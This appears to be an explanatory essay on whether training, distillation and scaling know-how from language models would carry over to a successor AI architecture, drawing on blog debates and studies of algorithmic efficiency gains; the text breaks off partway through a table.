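# Would know-how in training and distilling neural networks carry over to a new AI architecture?

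## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks that write text one piece at a time. Many researchers doubt that such models, however large, will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. If they are right, developers will need a different kind of system to reach AGI. How much of what developers learned from building language models would still help them?

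One can ask this question without deciding whether language models will fall short of AGI. The answer matters mainly for forecasts. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 2030 if language models suffice, and gives even odds that they won't. If the old know-how carries over and switching to a new architecture delays AGI by only one year, the doubt hardly matters, because AGI arrives in 2030 or 2031. If developers need thirty years to rebuild their know-how, half of the forecaster's probability moves to 2060.

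Some AI ideas succeeded within years, while others took decades. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, which expects only "a few months of confusion" if scaling stalls, gives examples. Five years passed between the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and ChatGPT. Another 43 years (1967 to 2010) separated the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, from modern deep learning. Neither gap isolates the value of old know-how, since the long one also includes decades of waiting for faster chips and larger datasets.

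Carry-over here means the share of know-how's benefit that remains when the architecture changes. For example, a training method that lets a Transformer reach a given performance with a quarter of the computation has what researchers call a compute-equivalent gain of four, or two doublings. If the same method only halves the computation that a successor needs, the gain is two, or one doubling, so half of the benefit has carried over.

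### How a network learns

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. For example, a toy network might be built only to continue the sentence "The river froze because it was". The words go in as lists of numbers. The network multiplies them by its weights and adds up the results, layer after layer, until it has a score for every word in its vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities, such as 0.20 for "cold".

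The architecture is the pattern of these computations, that is, what the network multiplies by what and which words can affect which others. The main mechanism in a Transformer is attention. At each token (a word or a piece of one), the network compares that token with every earlier one and takes more information from those that match well, so it can use information from "froze" when it processes "was". Two networks with the same architecture can have quite different abilities because their weights differ.

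Training needs a measure of error, called the training objective. For most language models the objective is next-token prediction, where the error is −ln *p* and *p* is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. If that word was "cold" and *p* was 0.20, the error is 1.61; if *p* was 1, the error is zero. Gradient descent then calculates a gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the error changes as the weight rises, and moves the weight in the direction that lowers the error. For a weight that adds directly to the score of "cold", the gradient is *p* − 1, or −0.8. With a learning rate (step size) of 0.1, the weight goes up by 0.08, and that change alone raises the probability of "cold" from 0.20 to about 0.213. Training does this for all the weights at once, over a vast amount of text.

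The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The calculation above uses plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Adam, a very common alternative, divides each step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been, so its first step would be the full learning rate of 0.1 whether the gradient was 0.8 or 0.008. Muon, a newer optimiser, adjusts whole matrices of weights together. A learning rate of 0.1 is ordinary for SGD but would ruin training with Adam in most networks, so even a change of optimiser can make a tuned learning rate useless.

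Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate, the number of layers and the number of examples per step. Developers find good values largely by trial on small models, then extrapolate to big ones. Scaling means adding weights, data and computation while keeping the method largely the same. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of that report, reports that the largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

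### Kinds of know-how

Know-how here means the methods, tools, data and skill that make a kind of system work well, whether or not anyone has written them down. These parts depend on different things.

Training methods include optimisers, hyperparameter settings and the sequence of stages that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. One of those stages is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers a model towards answers that people rate highly. Some of these methods are general. The optimiser Adam, for example, needs gradients, but they can come from any architecture. A table of good learning rates for one family of Transformers applies much more narrowly.

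Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or internal states of another, the teacher. A student would learn from the toy network's whole list of probabilities, including 0.20 for "cold" and perhaps 0.15 for "icy", whereas ordinary training uses only the word that came next.

Data pipelines collect text, remove duplicates and low-quality text, and add material that people or other models have written for training, such as problems with checkable answers. A clean set of such problems is equally useful for any network that reads text, but it may be of little use to a system that learns from video.

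Chips and software are the most expensive part. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel, and programmers have written libraries that spread one training run over thousands of them. A successor could use all this only if its calculations also consist of large, regular blocks of multiplication. Some of the software has narrower uses than the chips, because engineers have tuned it by hand for a single operation such as attention.

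Know-how also includes unwritten skill. An experienced engineer may recognise from the shape of an error curve that a training run is about to fail, or know which small experiments predict the behaviour of a large model. This kind is the hardest to study because little of it appears in papers and it moves with people when they change jobs.

### Four degrees of change

"A new architecture" can mean anything from a language model with one part replaced to a machine that has nothing in common with a language model. The table sorts new architectures by how much they differ from today's models.

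| Degree of change | What changes | What can stay | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New component | One part of the architecture | Objective, text data, gradient descent, chips | Linear attention for full attention |
| New objective | What the network learns to predict | Text data, gradient descent, chips, most of the architecture | Diffusion for next-token prediction |
| New learning regime | What the system learns from, or when it learns | Gradient descent, chips | World models trained on video; continual learning |
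| New computing basis | How the system computes or learns at all | Little that is specific to neural networks | No gradient descent, or no fit to GPUs |

The full attention used in Transformers compares each token with all earlier ones. A text of 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons, and one of 10,000 tokens takes about 50 million, a hundred times the work for ten times the text. Linear attention compresses the earlier text into a memory of fixed size, so the ten-thousandth token takes no more computation than the tenth, but the memory has to lose detail. Hybrid models combine a few layers of full attention with layers that need less computation. All these networks can still be trained to predict the next word, using the same text and the same chips.

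A diffusion language model learns a different task, which is to fill in words that have been blanked out at random ("The ___ froze because it was ___"). To write, it starts from a row of blanks and fills in many at a time over several passes. Most of the layers can be the same as before, but the network has to use the words on both sides of each blank.

A new learning regime also changes what a system learns from or when it learns. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued for world models, systems that learn from observation how the world behaves and can predict what an action will do. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, describes LeCun's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). JEPA compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts in terms of that summary,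 whereas a language model predicts words. A robot running one version, V-JEPA 2, learned to move objects on command without having seen those objects before. Continual learning is a separate idea in the same class. A continual learner would keep changing its weights during use, whereas the weights of today's language models stay fixed once training ends.

A diagnostic program from the 1970s illustrates what a new computing basis could look like. Researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and wrote the answers down as hundreds of if-then rules. Such a program has no weights for an optimiser to adjust. A system with weights could still run inefficiently on GPUs, for instance if its units fired at irregular moments, as nerve cells do, and left most of the chip's multipliers idle.

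Proposals can fit more than one of these categories (JEPA changes both the objective and the data), so it makes sense to classify each by the deepest change it makes. Critics of language models disagree about how deep a change AGI requires. As Astral Codex Ten reads them, LeCun expects AGI to come from within deep learning, while Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, expects it to come from deep learning combined with something else.

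The degree of change doesn't indicate the size of the gain. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes Altman, the head of OpenAI, betting on a new architecture that would improve on Transformers as much as they improved on LSTMs, older networks that pass a running memory from word to word. Marcus takes this as a retreat, but the bet would be compatible with a very modest degree of change. Despite its consequences, the move from LSTMs to Transformers kept gradient descent and next-word prediction, and it counts as a new component in the table.

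### What "dead end" can mean

People who call language models a dead end may be making any of three complaints, and each implies a different kind of successor.

One kind of limit is a ceiling on capability, meaning that some abilities will not appear at any scale. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists candidates from a 2025 report by a panel of AI researchers, including long-term planning, continuous learning and a structured memory for past episodes. How much would have to change depends on which ability is missing and why.

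A ceiling on affordability means that scaling still works in principle, but nobody can pay for it. Suppose that error falls in proportion to *C*^(−*b*), where *C* is the amount of computation used in training and *b* is a small number. Halving the error then takes 2^(1/*b*) times as much computation, which is about a million times as much when *b* = 0.05. A new component that does the same job with less computation might be enough to fix this.

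The third complaint is that the objective is wrong. On this view, more scale improves text prediction, but general intelligence requires something else. Critics often point to how much experience present systems need. The article in Transformer compares a learner driver in Florida, who must log 50 supervised hours, with Waymo's self-driving system, which has covered more than 200 million miles. Waymo's system is not a language model, so the comparison is evidence against current machine learning in general. If the objective is at fault, a form of attention that needs less compute will not help, and the successor has to differ at least in what it learns to predict.

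The 2025 report also contains a survey that gives some idea of how common these doubts were. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional body, convened a panel of 24 researchers and surveyed the wider field. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* gives the best-known result, that 76% of the 475 respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That wording covers more than language models. The 76% may also be a share of fewer than 475 people, because respondents could skip topics. According to AAAI (2025), slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied systems. Two thirds of the respondents gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19% gave corporate research, where the largest models are developed.

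In the same survey, 61.8% of respondents said that symbolic techniques, meaning explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. They apparently expected a successor built in good part on a new computing basis, which is the case where know-how from training neural networks would help least.

These opinions all date from early 2025 or before, and current approaches have advanced a great deal since. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which a system has to explore, work out the goal and plan towards it. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table of scores from the organisation behind the test, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July 2026, GPT-6 at 99.95% in September and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the September score was achieved with software that preserved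 the model's reasoning between moves. On the standard setup, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to, it scored 62.7%. The model also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and it wrote down the mechanics of the games as compact logical rules. This counts against the 2025 view that language models could not build a model of an unfamiliar world.

Progress in mathematics was just as fast. In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. On October 6 the company announced that agents running the same model had solved at least 372 more long-standing problems, out of 4,000 it had posed. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the average solution took about as much computation as three hours of reasoning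 with OpenAI's public models. This is evidence that the cost of using a model will not soon limit progress, though the figure leaves out the cost of training it.

Of the items on the 2025 list, continual learning is the least related to these results. In both ARC-AGI-3 setups, the model kept notes or earlier reasoning from one move to the next, which is different from changing its weights.

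## The argument for carry-over and the objections to it

People have argued about carry-over mostly in blog posts and comment threads. One of the clearest exchanges began with Yarrow Bouchard's *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bouchard predicted that something better than language models will eventually appear, but that it will almost certainly take more than seven years to go from conception to a working AGI.

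Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, also doubts that language models lead to AGI, but he thought Bouchard far too confident. In 2018, he argued, almost everyone would have called it absurd to predict that an obscure method, little more than a paper or two, would pass PhD exams in every field and solve new olympiad problems within seven years, yet language models did. He added that this comparison probably understates how fast a successor could develop, because researchers in 2018 had far less computing power, immature versions of PyTorch and JAX (software libraries for building and training neural networks) and few experts in splitting a calculation across many chips. He presumed that without these bottlenecks language models would have reached today's level years earlier.

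Bouchard objected that the tools were already available, since PyTorch had been public since January 2017 and JAX came out in December 2018. Byrnes answered that he meant their quality. A feature added to PyTorch in 2023 makes code run up to twice as fast. Free software for saving partly trained models, scheduling jobs and monitoring training runs also seemed to him to have improved a great deal, though he doesn't train large models himself.

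The more serious objection, from a commenter called titotal, is that engineers have presumably tuned most of these resources to the current kind of AI, and the question is what happens if that kind fails. Titotal thought some of the work would carry over but new bottlenecks would probably appear. By Byrnes's reasoning, titotal wrote, someone in 2020 could have concluded from all the optimisation behind Google searches that the data work for language models would be instantaneous.

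Byrnes agreed that only part of the toolkit would be useful. His examples were JAX, which people already use for calculations unrelated to deep learning, and two products of the "big data" years, Docker and Kubernetes. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run, and Kubernetes runs such packages across many machines. Both later helped people train neural networks, though Byrnes claimed only that they made "more than zero difference". They also answer the analogy quite well, because Google's engineers designed Kubernetes after years of running search and other services on their own clusters. Some of the effort behind search therefore did reach language models, even if the formulas for ranking web pages did not.

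Bouchard then conceded the point for tools like Docker, which work with any software, but doubted it for PyTorch outside deep learning. For ideas within deep learning but outside its mainstream, Bouchard's answer was "I simply don't know". Those ideas include linear attention, diffusion language models and LeCun's world models, so the exchange didn't settle the question for most of the proposed successors. Nobody in it estimated how much would carry over either. Docker is evidence that a tool can outlive its intended purpose, but it doesn't show how many years the tool saved.

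The two also counted time from different starting points. Bouchard mentioned the 41 years between backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients, and the image-recognition network AlexNet. Byrnes accepted that getting from a first obscure paper to AGI takes much longer than seven years, but he was counting from the last obscure paper before the method becomes impressive enough for everyone to notice. Most of the inherited resources help only after that point, because a huge data centre is of little use to someone who doesn't yet know what to run on it. They also belong to a few companies. Bouchard pointed out that the big laboratories can get a computer that matches one common estimate of the brain's power, but most researchers with an untested idea can't, and they struggle to get funding at all.

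### Common ancestors and Lindy's law

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has a more optimistic version of the argument. He treats the history of AI as an evolutionary tree, on which neural networks branch off in the 1950s, modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017 and chatbots in 2022. Two of today's chatbots have a very recent common ancestor, and how much a successor shares with language models depends on how far back their common ancestor is. Alexander expects the successor to use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning, because that seems a reasonable way to imitate the brain's learning on a computer. If he is right, the two lines split after 2010 and share everything before then.

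The tree probably understates carry-over, because engineers can copy techniques from any branch, while a species cannot inherit traits from its cousins. For example, developers first used human feedback to train language models on a large scale around 2022, but they could also use it to train a successor whose architecture split off in 2010. The comparison with the brain is weaker support for carry-over because, although brains are networks of nerve cells, nobody has shown that they learn by anything like gradient descent.

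Alexander then estimates when the next breakthrough will come, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they already have. Language models were nine years old in 2026, so he expects an advance of that size in nine years, and he expects one as large as deep learning in sixteen. He puts a 25% chance on the first arriving within three years and a 25% chance on the second arriving within five.

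These figures match a formula that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in 1993. If something has lasted *A* years, the chance that it lasts at least *Y* × *A* more years is 1/(1 + *Y*). The chance is 75% when *Y* = 1/3, which means at least three more years for language models and a little over five for deep learning. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander defends the rule with the example of a geyser. A visitor should think an eruption within the hour quite likely if they know only that the geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, but should not expect one if they know only that it last erupted 100,000 years ago. He limits the rule to "conditions of true ignorance".

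That limit is a problem for the forecast. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, tried Gott's formula on cases with known answers. It gives a woman celebrating her fiftieth birthday a one-in-three chance of living past 150. It also fails for an excited atom with an average lifetime of 20 minutes. If the atom has already lasted 15 minutes, the formula gives it a 20% chance of lasting another hour. The true chance is 5%, because atoms don't age and the first 15 minutes are irrelevant. The sequel, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), shows that the formula holds when an observer knows that something is under way but not how old it is. Once the age is known, the forecast depends on what the observer already believed about how long such things last.

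Alexander knows the ages, so his result depends on such a belief. An alternative assumption is that breakthroughs, like atomic decays, occur at random at a constant average rate. His list of landmarks has gaps of 7 years between deep learning and the Transformer and 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron and deep learning. An average wait of 7 years gives a 25% chance of a breakthrough within 2 years. An average wait of 43 years gives a 25% chance within about 12 years, and only 11% within 5. On these assumptions, three years is if anything too long for a 25% chance of an advance like the Transformer, while five looks much too short for one like deep learning. Each estimate rests on a single gap, so we can learn little from the record.

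The law is also ambiguous, because Alexander describes it in one place as an average and in another as a median. In Gott's formula, nine years is the median, and the average is infinite because extremely long waits are too likely. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives the other reading, in which the average remaining life is proportional to the present age. If the average is nine years, the median is 3.7 years and there is a one-in-four chance that the wait ends within 1.4 years.

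All this concerns when the discovery will come. Alexander deals with carry-over separately, in a few sentences. He writes that most of the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that "we've already scaled up". He adds that if someone discovers a new method in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could supply enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

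Alexander doesn't say how much of the five years went into building data centres and how much into learning to train large Transformers without failed runs. Any successor could use the data centres, but the training methods would help only if they still worked on the new design. He also expects laboratories to avoid new approaches for as long as language models keep improving, and then to try the proposals they "already have lying around". If so, nobody will have run those proposals at full scale by the time they are needed, and all the failed runs would have to fit into the few months he allows for confusion. However, a laboratory could test dozens of the proposals at once on a cluster that nobody had in 2017.

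### How much work would be left

Byrnes expects a fast transition for a more radical reason, which has little to do with tools. He thinks the human cortex runs one fairly simple learning algorithm, which nobody has yet understood, and that the next kind of AI will use something similar. He guesses that once such a system does anything impressive that language models cannot do, reaching superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 more person-years of research (superintelligence here means AI much better than people at essentially everything). Training might need no more than a single gaming GPU. In early 2026 he told Liron, the host of the podcast Doom Debates, that this kind of AI could go from near-total obscurity to superintelligence in a year or two, or less.

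In the same interview, Byrnes said that expertise in airplane design doesn't necessarily help anyone build a better rocket. This seems to contradict his reply to Bouchard, but the two statements are consistent if he means that general tools such as JAX carry over while knowledge of how to design a good language model does not. Whether that design knowledge carries over hardly matters for his forecast. If 30 person-years of work remain and old algorithms could save half of them, the saving is 15 person-years, or six months' work for a team of 30.

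Carry-over could save much more work before the first impressive result, which is when Byrnes thinks most of the work will happen. He estimates that the new approach is "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that so little would remain. He expects people to find a weak version of the new method first, perhaps one that needs a thousand times more computation than a brain to reach the same level. They would run it in the data centres built for language models, combine it with language models where that helped, and improve it step by step. He expects this to take from six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade. His best counterexample is the language model. He argues that a 30-page guide could explain its core, yet it took years of research to get from that core to present systems.

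Byrnes replies that language models are a special case. Because they copy what people have written, they become impressive while they still have a lot of room to improve. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did, so its development would be nearly complete by the time it could impress anyone. He also doubts that adding parts of such a system to language models would achieve much, since he thinks the essential part is the cortex's algorithm and developers already use the other mechanisms, such as learning from reward.

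Greenblatt interprets the record of Go programs differently. Based on AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, he estimates that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times more computation. Whether that is a long way depends on how much computing power is available, so the inherited data centres would help.

Greenblatt and Byrnes both expect a fairly short wait after the first impressive result, but for almost opposite reasons. Greenblatt expects the successor to use much of what already exists, while Byrnes expects it to need very little work. I would not put much weight on Byrnes's figure of 30 person-years, because it rests on a theory of the cortex that nobody has been able to turn into a working system. The history of language models is one case against the figure, though there researchers could measure what the years of work consisted of, as Byrnes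 later tried to do.

### What LeCun and Marcus would keep

The phrase "dead end" overstates how much the two best-known critics of language models want to discard. LeCun objects to the training objective and the data. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he called for systems that plan using world models trained on images, video, audio and scientific measurements. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over a billion dollars to build these models.

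French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* explains why LeCun broke with generative models, which predict every detail of their output. A model can predict the next word of a sentence, he argues, but nobody can predict every pixel of the next video frame, because most of what happens in the world is unpredictable. JEPA avoids this problem by predicting only an abstract summary. LeCun thinks there is plenty of data for this, since he estimates that a child's visual cortex receives about 10^14 bytes in four years, roughly as much as all the public text on the internet.

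He would keep neural networks and gradient descent. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* points out that he would also keep self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data without human labels. Language models also learn this way.

Marcus writes in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that the failures of language models don't mean that neural networks or deep learning are dead, since language models are "just one form" of them. He wants to combine networks with conventional algorithms, which he considers better at jobs such as playing chess and running databases. In Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, he counts as a hybrid any system that uses both symbols and neural networks, even if it learned to handle the symbols by itself. Developers of such a system could keep their methods for training the network and draw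 on decades of ordinary software for the rest. But they lack a proven way to make the two parts learn together, and Scientific American quotes LeCun calling the symbolic approach "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn.

### The argument in steps

Put together from Byrnes and Alexander, the argument that a dead end would cost little time needs six premises:

1. Someone will discover a workable successor soon, or already has.
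2. Language models took years mainly because people first had to build chips, software, datasets and training methods, and acquire the skill to use them.
3. The successor will need the same kinds of resources.
4. The existing ones will suit it with little rework.
5. The companies that own them will quickly put them to that use.
6. The successor will not need anything slow to develop that language models never needed.

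The premise about an early discovery has poor support, as the trouble with Lindy's law shows, but someone could reject it and still believe in carry-over. Experiments can test how much rework the old methods need, and AI agents might do some of it. The weakest premise in the case for carry-over is the last one, which concerns titotal's point about new bottlenecks. Evidence about old know-how can't establish this premise. Even if every tool from the language-model era worked perfectly on a robot that learns from experience, its developers might still spend years collecting that experience. A continual learner might also need a way to change its weights every day without losing old skills, a problem that developers of today's chatbots avoid by freezing the weights.

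### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the first development took *T* years, stage *i* took a share *s*ᵢ of that time, and a fraction *t*ᵢ of the work in that stage carries over. If the stages follow one another, developing the successor takes *T* × Σ *s*ᵢ(1 − *t*ᵢ) years. The numbers below are purely illustrative and assume the first development took ten years.

| Stage | Years the first time | Carry-over | Years left |
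| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and data centres | 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Software and data | 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| General training methods | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Tuning specific to the architecture | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 10 | | 3.0 |

The successor needs three years instead of ten, and a third of that goes into architecture-specific tuning, which took only a tenth of the time at first. If the tuning had taken four years and the chips one, the successor would need 5.7 years, and at least four even if everything else carried over completely. An estimate of carry-over that leaves out the least portable stage can therefore be badly wrong, however accurate it is about the others. The formula also leaves out any stage that language models never went through, so the time needed for new bottlenecks has to be added to its result.

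The formula is unreliable when stages run in parallel, as they did for language models, whose developers improved algorithms while chipmakers improved chips. Suppose both efforts took the same ten years. If the chips carry over fully and the algorithms not at all, the formula gives five years, but the successor needs ten because the work on algorithms takes as long as before. The formula can also overestimate the time. If the chips took ten years and half of that work carries over, while the algorithms took four years and none of that work does, the formula gives 6.4 years. The successor needs only five, because the new work on algorithms finishes while the chips are still under development.

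The years spent on a resource are therefore a poor estimate of the years it will save if it was developed in parallel with other work. A better estimate requires knowing how much sooner language models would have arrived if the resource had existed from the start. Byrnes's remark about the bottlenecks of 2018 is a claim about this, but he gives no figure more precise than "years".

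## Statistical studies of where past efficiency gains came from

If developers abandoned the Transformer, some of what they have learned since 2017 would become useless. One way to estimate how much is to check which past improvements in training efficiency depend on the Transformer.

The standard measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the computation needed for a given performance. Because gains multiply, it is convenient to divide up credit by counting doublings. If one improvement gives a 2× gain and another gives 8×, together they give 16×, and the first contributes one of the four doublings.

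A single number for an efficiency gain can mislead if the gain depends on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the gain as a function *f*(*C*). If the old method uses *C* operations, the new one reaches the same performance with *C*/*f*(*C*). They call an improvement scale-invariant if *f* is constant and scale-dependent if it changes with *C*. If *f* rises with *C*, tests on small models understate the gain for large ones.

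### The 22,000-fold estimate

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known estimate of efficiency gains in language models. They used statistics to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation in the published results of hundreds of models. They concluded that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a roughly 22,000-fold reduction between 2012 and 2023. Training computation grew about ten-million-fold over the same period.

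This separation is difficult to make from historical data because the models with the best methods also tended to use the most computation. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for such correlations might lower the estimate by a factor of about ten.

Ho and colleagues attribute an efficiency gain of about 60-fold to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. That is 5.9 of the 14.4 doublings in their total, so by their figures one change of architecture produced about 40% of the progress. The remaining 8.5 doublings could have come from methods that work on any network or from adjustments that only suit Transformers.

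### Removing components one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of the gain by experiment. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and retuned the learning rate. Then they measured how much more computation the model needed to reduce its average error, −ln *p*, to 5.3.

Most of the differences were small. The largest was a gain of 1.87 from normalising before each layer's calculation, where the original Transformer did it afterwards. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range. Using a variant of Adam instead of SGD gave 1.67, a newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44, and a newer activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer) gave 1.17. The learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

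The combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. When the researchers reverted four components together, multiplying the separate effects predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was 1.33-fold. Multiplying all the separate gains predicts that the modern Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM at this level of error, but it was measured at 7.9 times. The researchers attribute this to the parts being suited to one another. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so replacing only the engine exaggerates how much engines have improved.

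If this is right, a component may lose some of its value when developers move it into an unfamiliar architecture. Adam may be an example, since most of the best LSTMs used other optimisers. However, the developers of a successor architecture would also have less to lose than a list of separate gains suggests.

### A gain that grows with scale

To see whether size matters, Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models on the same web text: modern Transformers of up to 29 million parameters, "retro" Transformers with the four older components, and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters. Because text is partly unpredictable, they assumed that no model can get its error below 1.9, and they measured how fast the rest of the error fell as training compute (*C*) grew. It fell as *C*^(−0.093) for modern Transformers, *C*^(−0.089) for retro ones and *C*^(−0.067) for LSTMs.

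These exponents determine how the gain changes with computation. If the reducible error is *A* × *C*^(−*a*) for the old method and *B* × *C*^(−*b*) for the new one, setting the two errors equal shows that *f*(*C*) grows in proportion to *C*^(1 − *a*/*b*). For LSTMs and modern Transformers the exponent is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. The advantage was 7.9-fold at an error of 5.3 and 29-fold at a stricter threshold of 4.4. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives about 77-fold. The modern and retro Transformers have almost the same exponent, so the newer components help large models about as much as small ones.

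The other scale-dependent improvement is in how developers divide computation between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in computation for a larger model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Gundlach and colleagues used the published formulas to calculate a gain of 3.7 for 2023. A new architecture might need a different ratio, but its developers would know how to look for it and which mistakes to avoid.

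For a typical notable model of 2023, which used about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the extrapolated total efficiency gain is 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings. The Transformer contributes 8.5 of these (352-fold), Chinchilla scaling 1.9 and everything else 1.4. The first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the doublings.

This also explains how one discovery can look like years of steady progress. If developers train the same kind of Transformer with more computation every year, its efficiency relative to an LSTM keeps rising even though nobody has invented anything new. In one such calculation, Gundlach and colleagues find that efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow relative to an ordinary Transformer.

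### How reliable the total is

The experiments were about five orders of magnitude smaller than the training runs they are supposed to explain. When the researchers varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, keeping the measured error at 10^16 operations fixed, the total efficiency gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

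The total has also changed between versions of the paper. In their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Gundlach and colleagues put it at 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure. The share attributed to a few changes has varied much less. In a summary of an earlier version, their laboratory, MIT FutureTech, gave 91% for the larger training runs of 2025. The claim that a few changes dominate is therefore better supported than any particular total.

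The comparison may be unfair to LSTMs, since there is little research on how to scale them. Gundlach and colleagues accept that searching thoroughly for settings at every size might narrow the gap. They write that the field took many years to find the best way to scale Transformers, and that other architectures might need a similar effort. That would be substantial work for a successor to the Transformer, and no count of past gains includes it.

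Some know-how carried over in the researchers' own experiments. Guides to training LSTMs recommended dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to stop it from memorising its data. Developers of large Transformers usually omit dropout because they have so much text that memorising is a minor problem. When the researchers omitted it from a small LSTM, the error fell from 6.5 to 5.9, so the old advice depended more on the amount of data than on the architecture.

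### What a successor could lose

These results can be read as encouraging for carry-over. Apart from the Transformer itself and Chinchilla scaling, a decade of improvements raised efficiency by a factor of 2.6. Suppose a successor lost all of these improvements but otherwise matched the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the successor would reach any given performance only about eight months late.

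But that factor may be too low. It includes a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. Gundlach and colleagues took this figure from other research and did not test it. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two papers with much higher estimates, 7-fold at 10^22 operations and 20-fold at 10^20. Using these estimates instead raises the factor from 2.6 to between 9 and 26. Much of the mixture-of-experts gain might survive a change of attention mechanism, because the sub-networks usually replace a different part of the Transformer.

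The 352-fold gain from the Transformer can't carry over to a successor that doesn't use it. An equivalent gain has to come from the successor's own design, and if it scales better than the Transformer, the computers already built for language models become especially useful. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a scale-dependent improvement may look modest or even harmful in small experiments, so researchers may need large ones to recognise it. Forethought imagines a world that never discovered the Transformer. On the computers of 2026, even an awful implementation of it would obviously beat an LSTM, because it might still be a hundred times better, rather than a thousand. So with enough computation, a new architecture could succeed before anyone has learned to tune it.

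A small loss of know-how hardly matters to a successor that is already far ahead of the Transformer, but it could delay one that is about to catch up. Suppose the successor's advantage grows with computation *C* as *C*^0.28, like the Transformer's over the LSTM, and lost know-how makes it 2.6 times less efficient. It then needs 2.6^(1/0.28), or about 30, times as much computation to overtake the Transformer. If computation grows 4.1-fold a year, that is a delay of about 2.4 years.

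All these calculations assume that the old method could reach the same performance with enough computation. If language models have a ceiling on capability and the successor exceeds it, no amount of computation would let them match it, and the compute-equivalent gain is undefined. Researchers also can't use next-token error to compare language models with a system such as JEPA, which doesn't predict words.

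### Byrnes's breakdown

Byrnes took up these results because he disagreed with Greenblatt over how much work remains after a method first succeeds. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) sorts the progress of language models into five categories. He doesn't discuss whether each kind of progress would carry over to a new architecture, so the last column of the table is a judgement based on what each kind depends on.

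| Kind of progress | Byrnes's estimate of its size | Likely carry-over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning algorithm | The Transformer, then perhaps 10× since 2018 | Mixed: fair for optimisers and mixtures of experts, poor for attention |
| Longer texts | Very important, no figure | Poor, but a successor may not need it |
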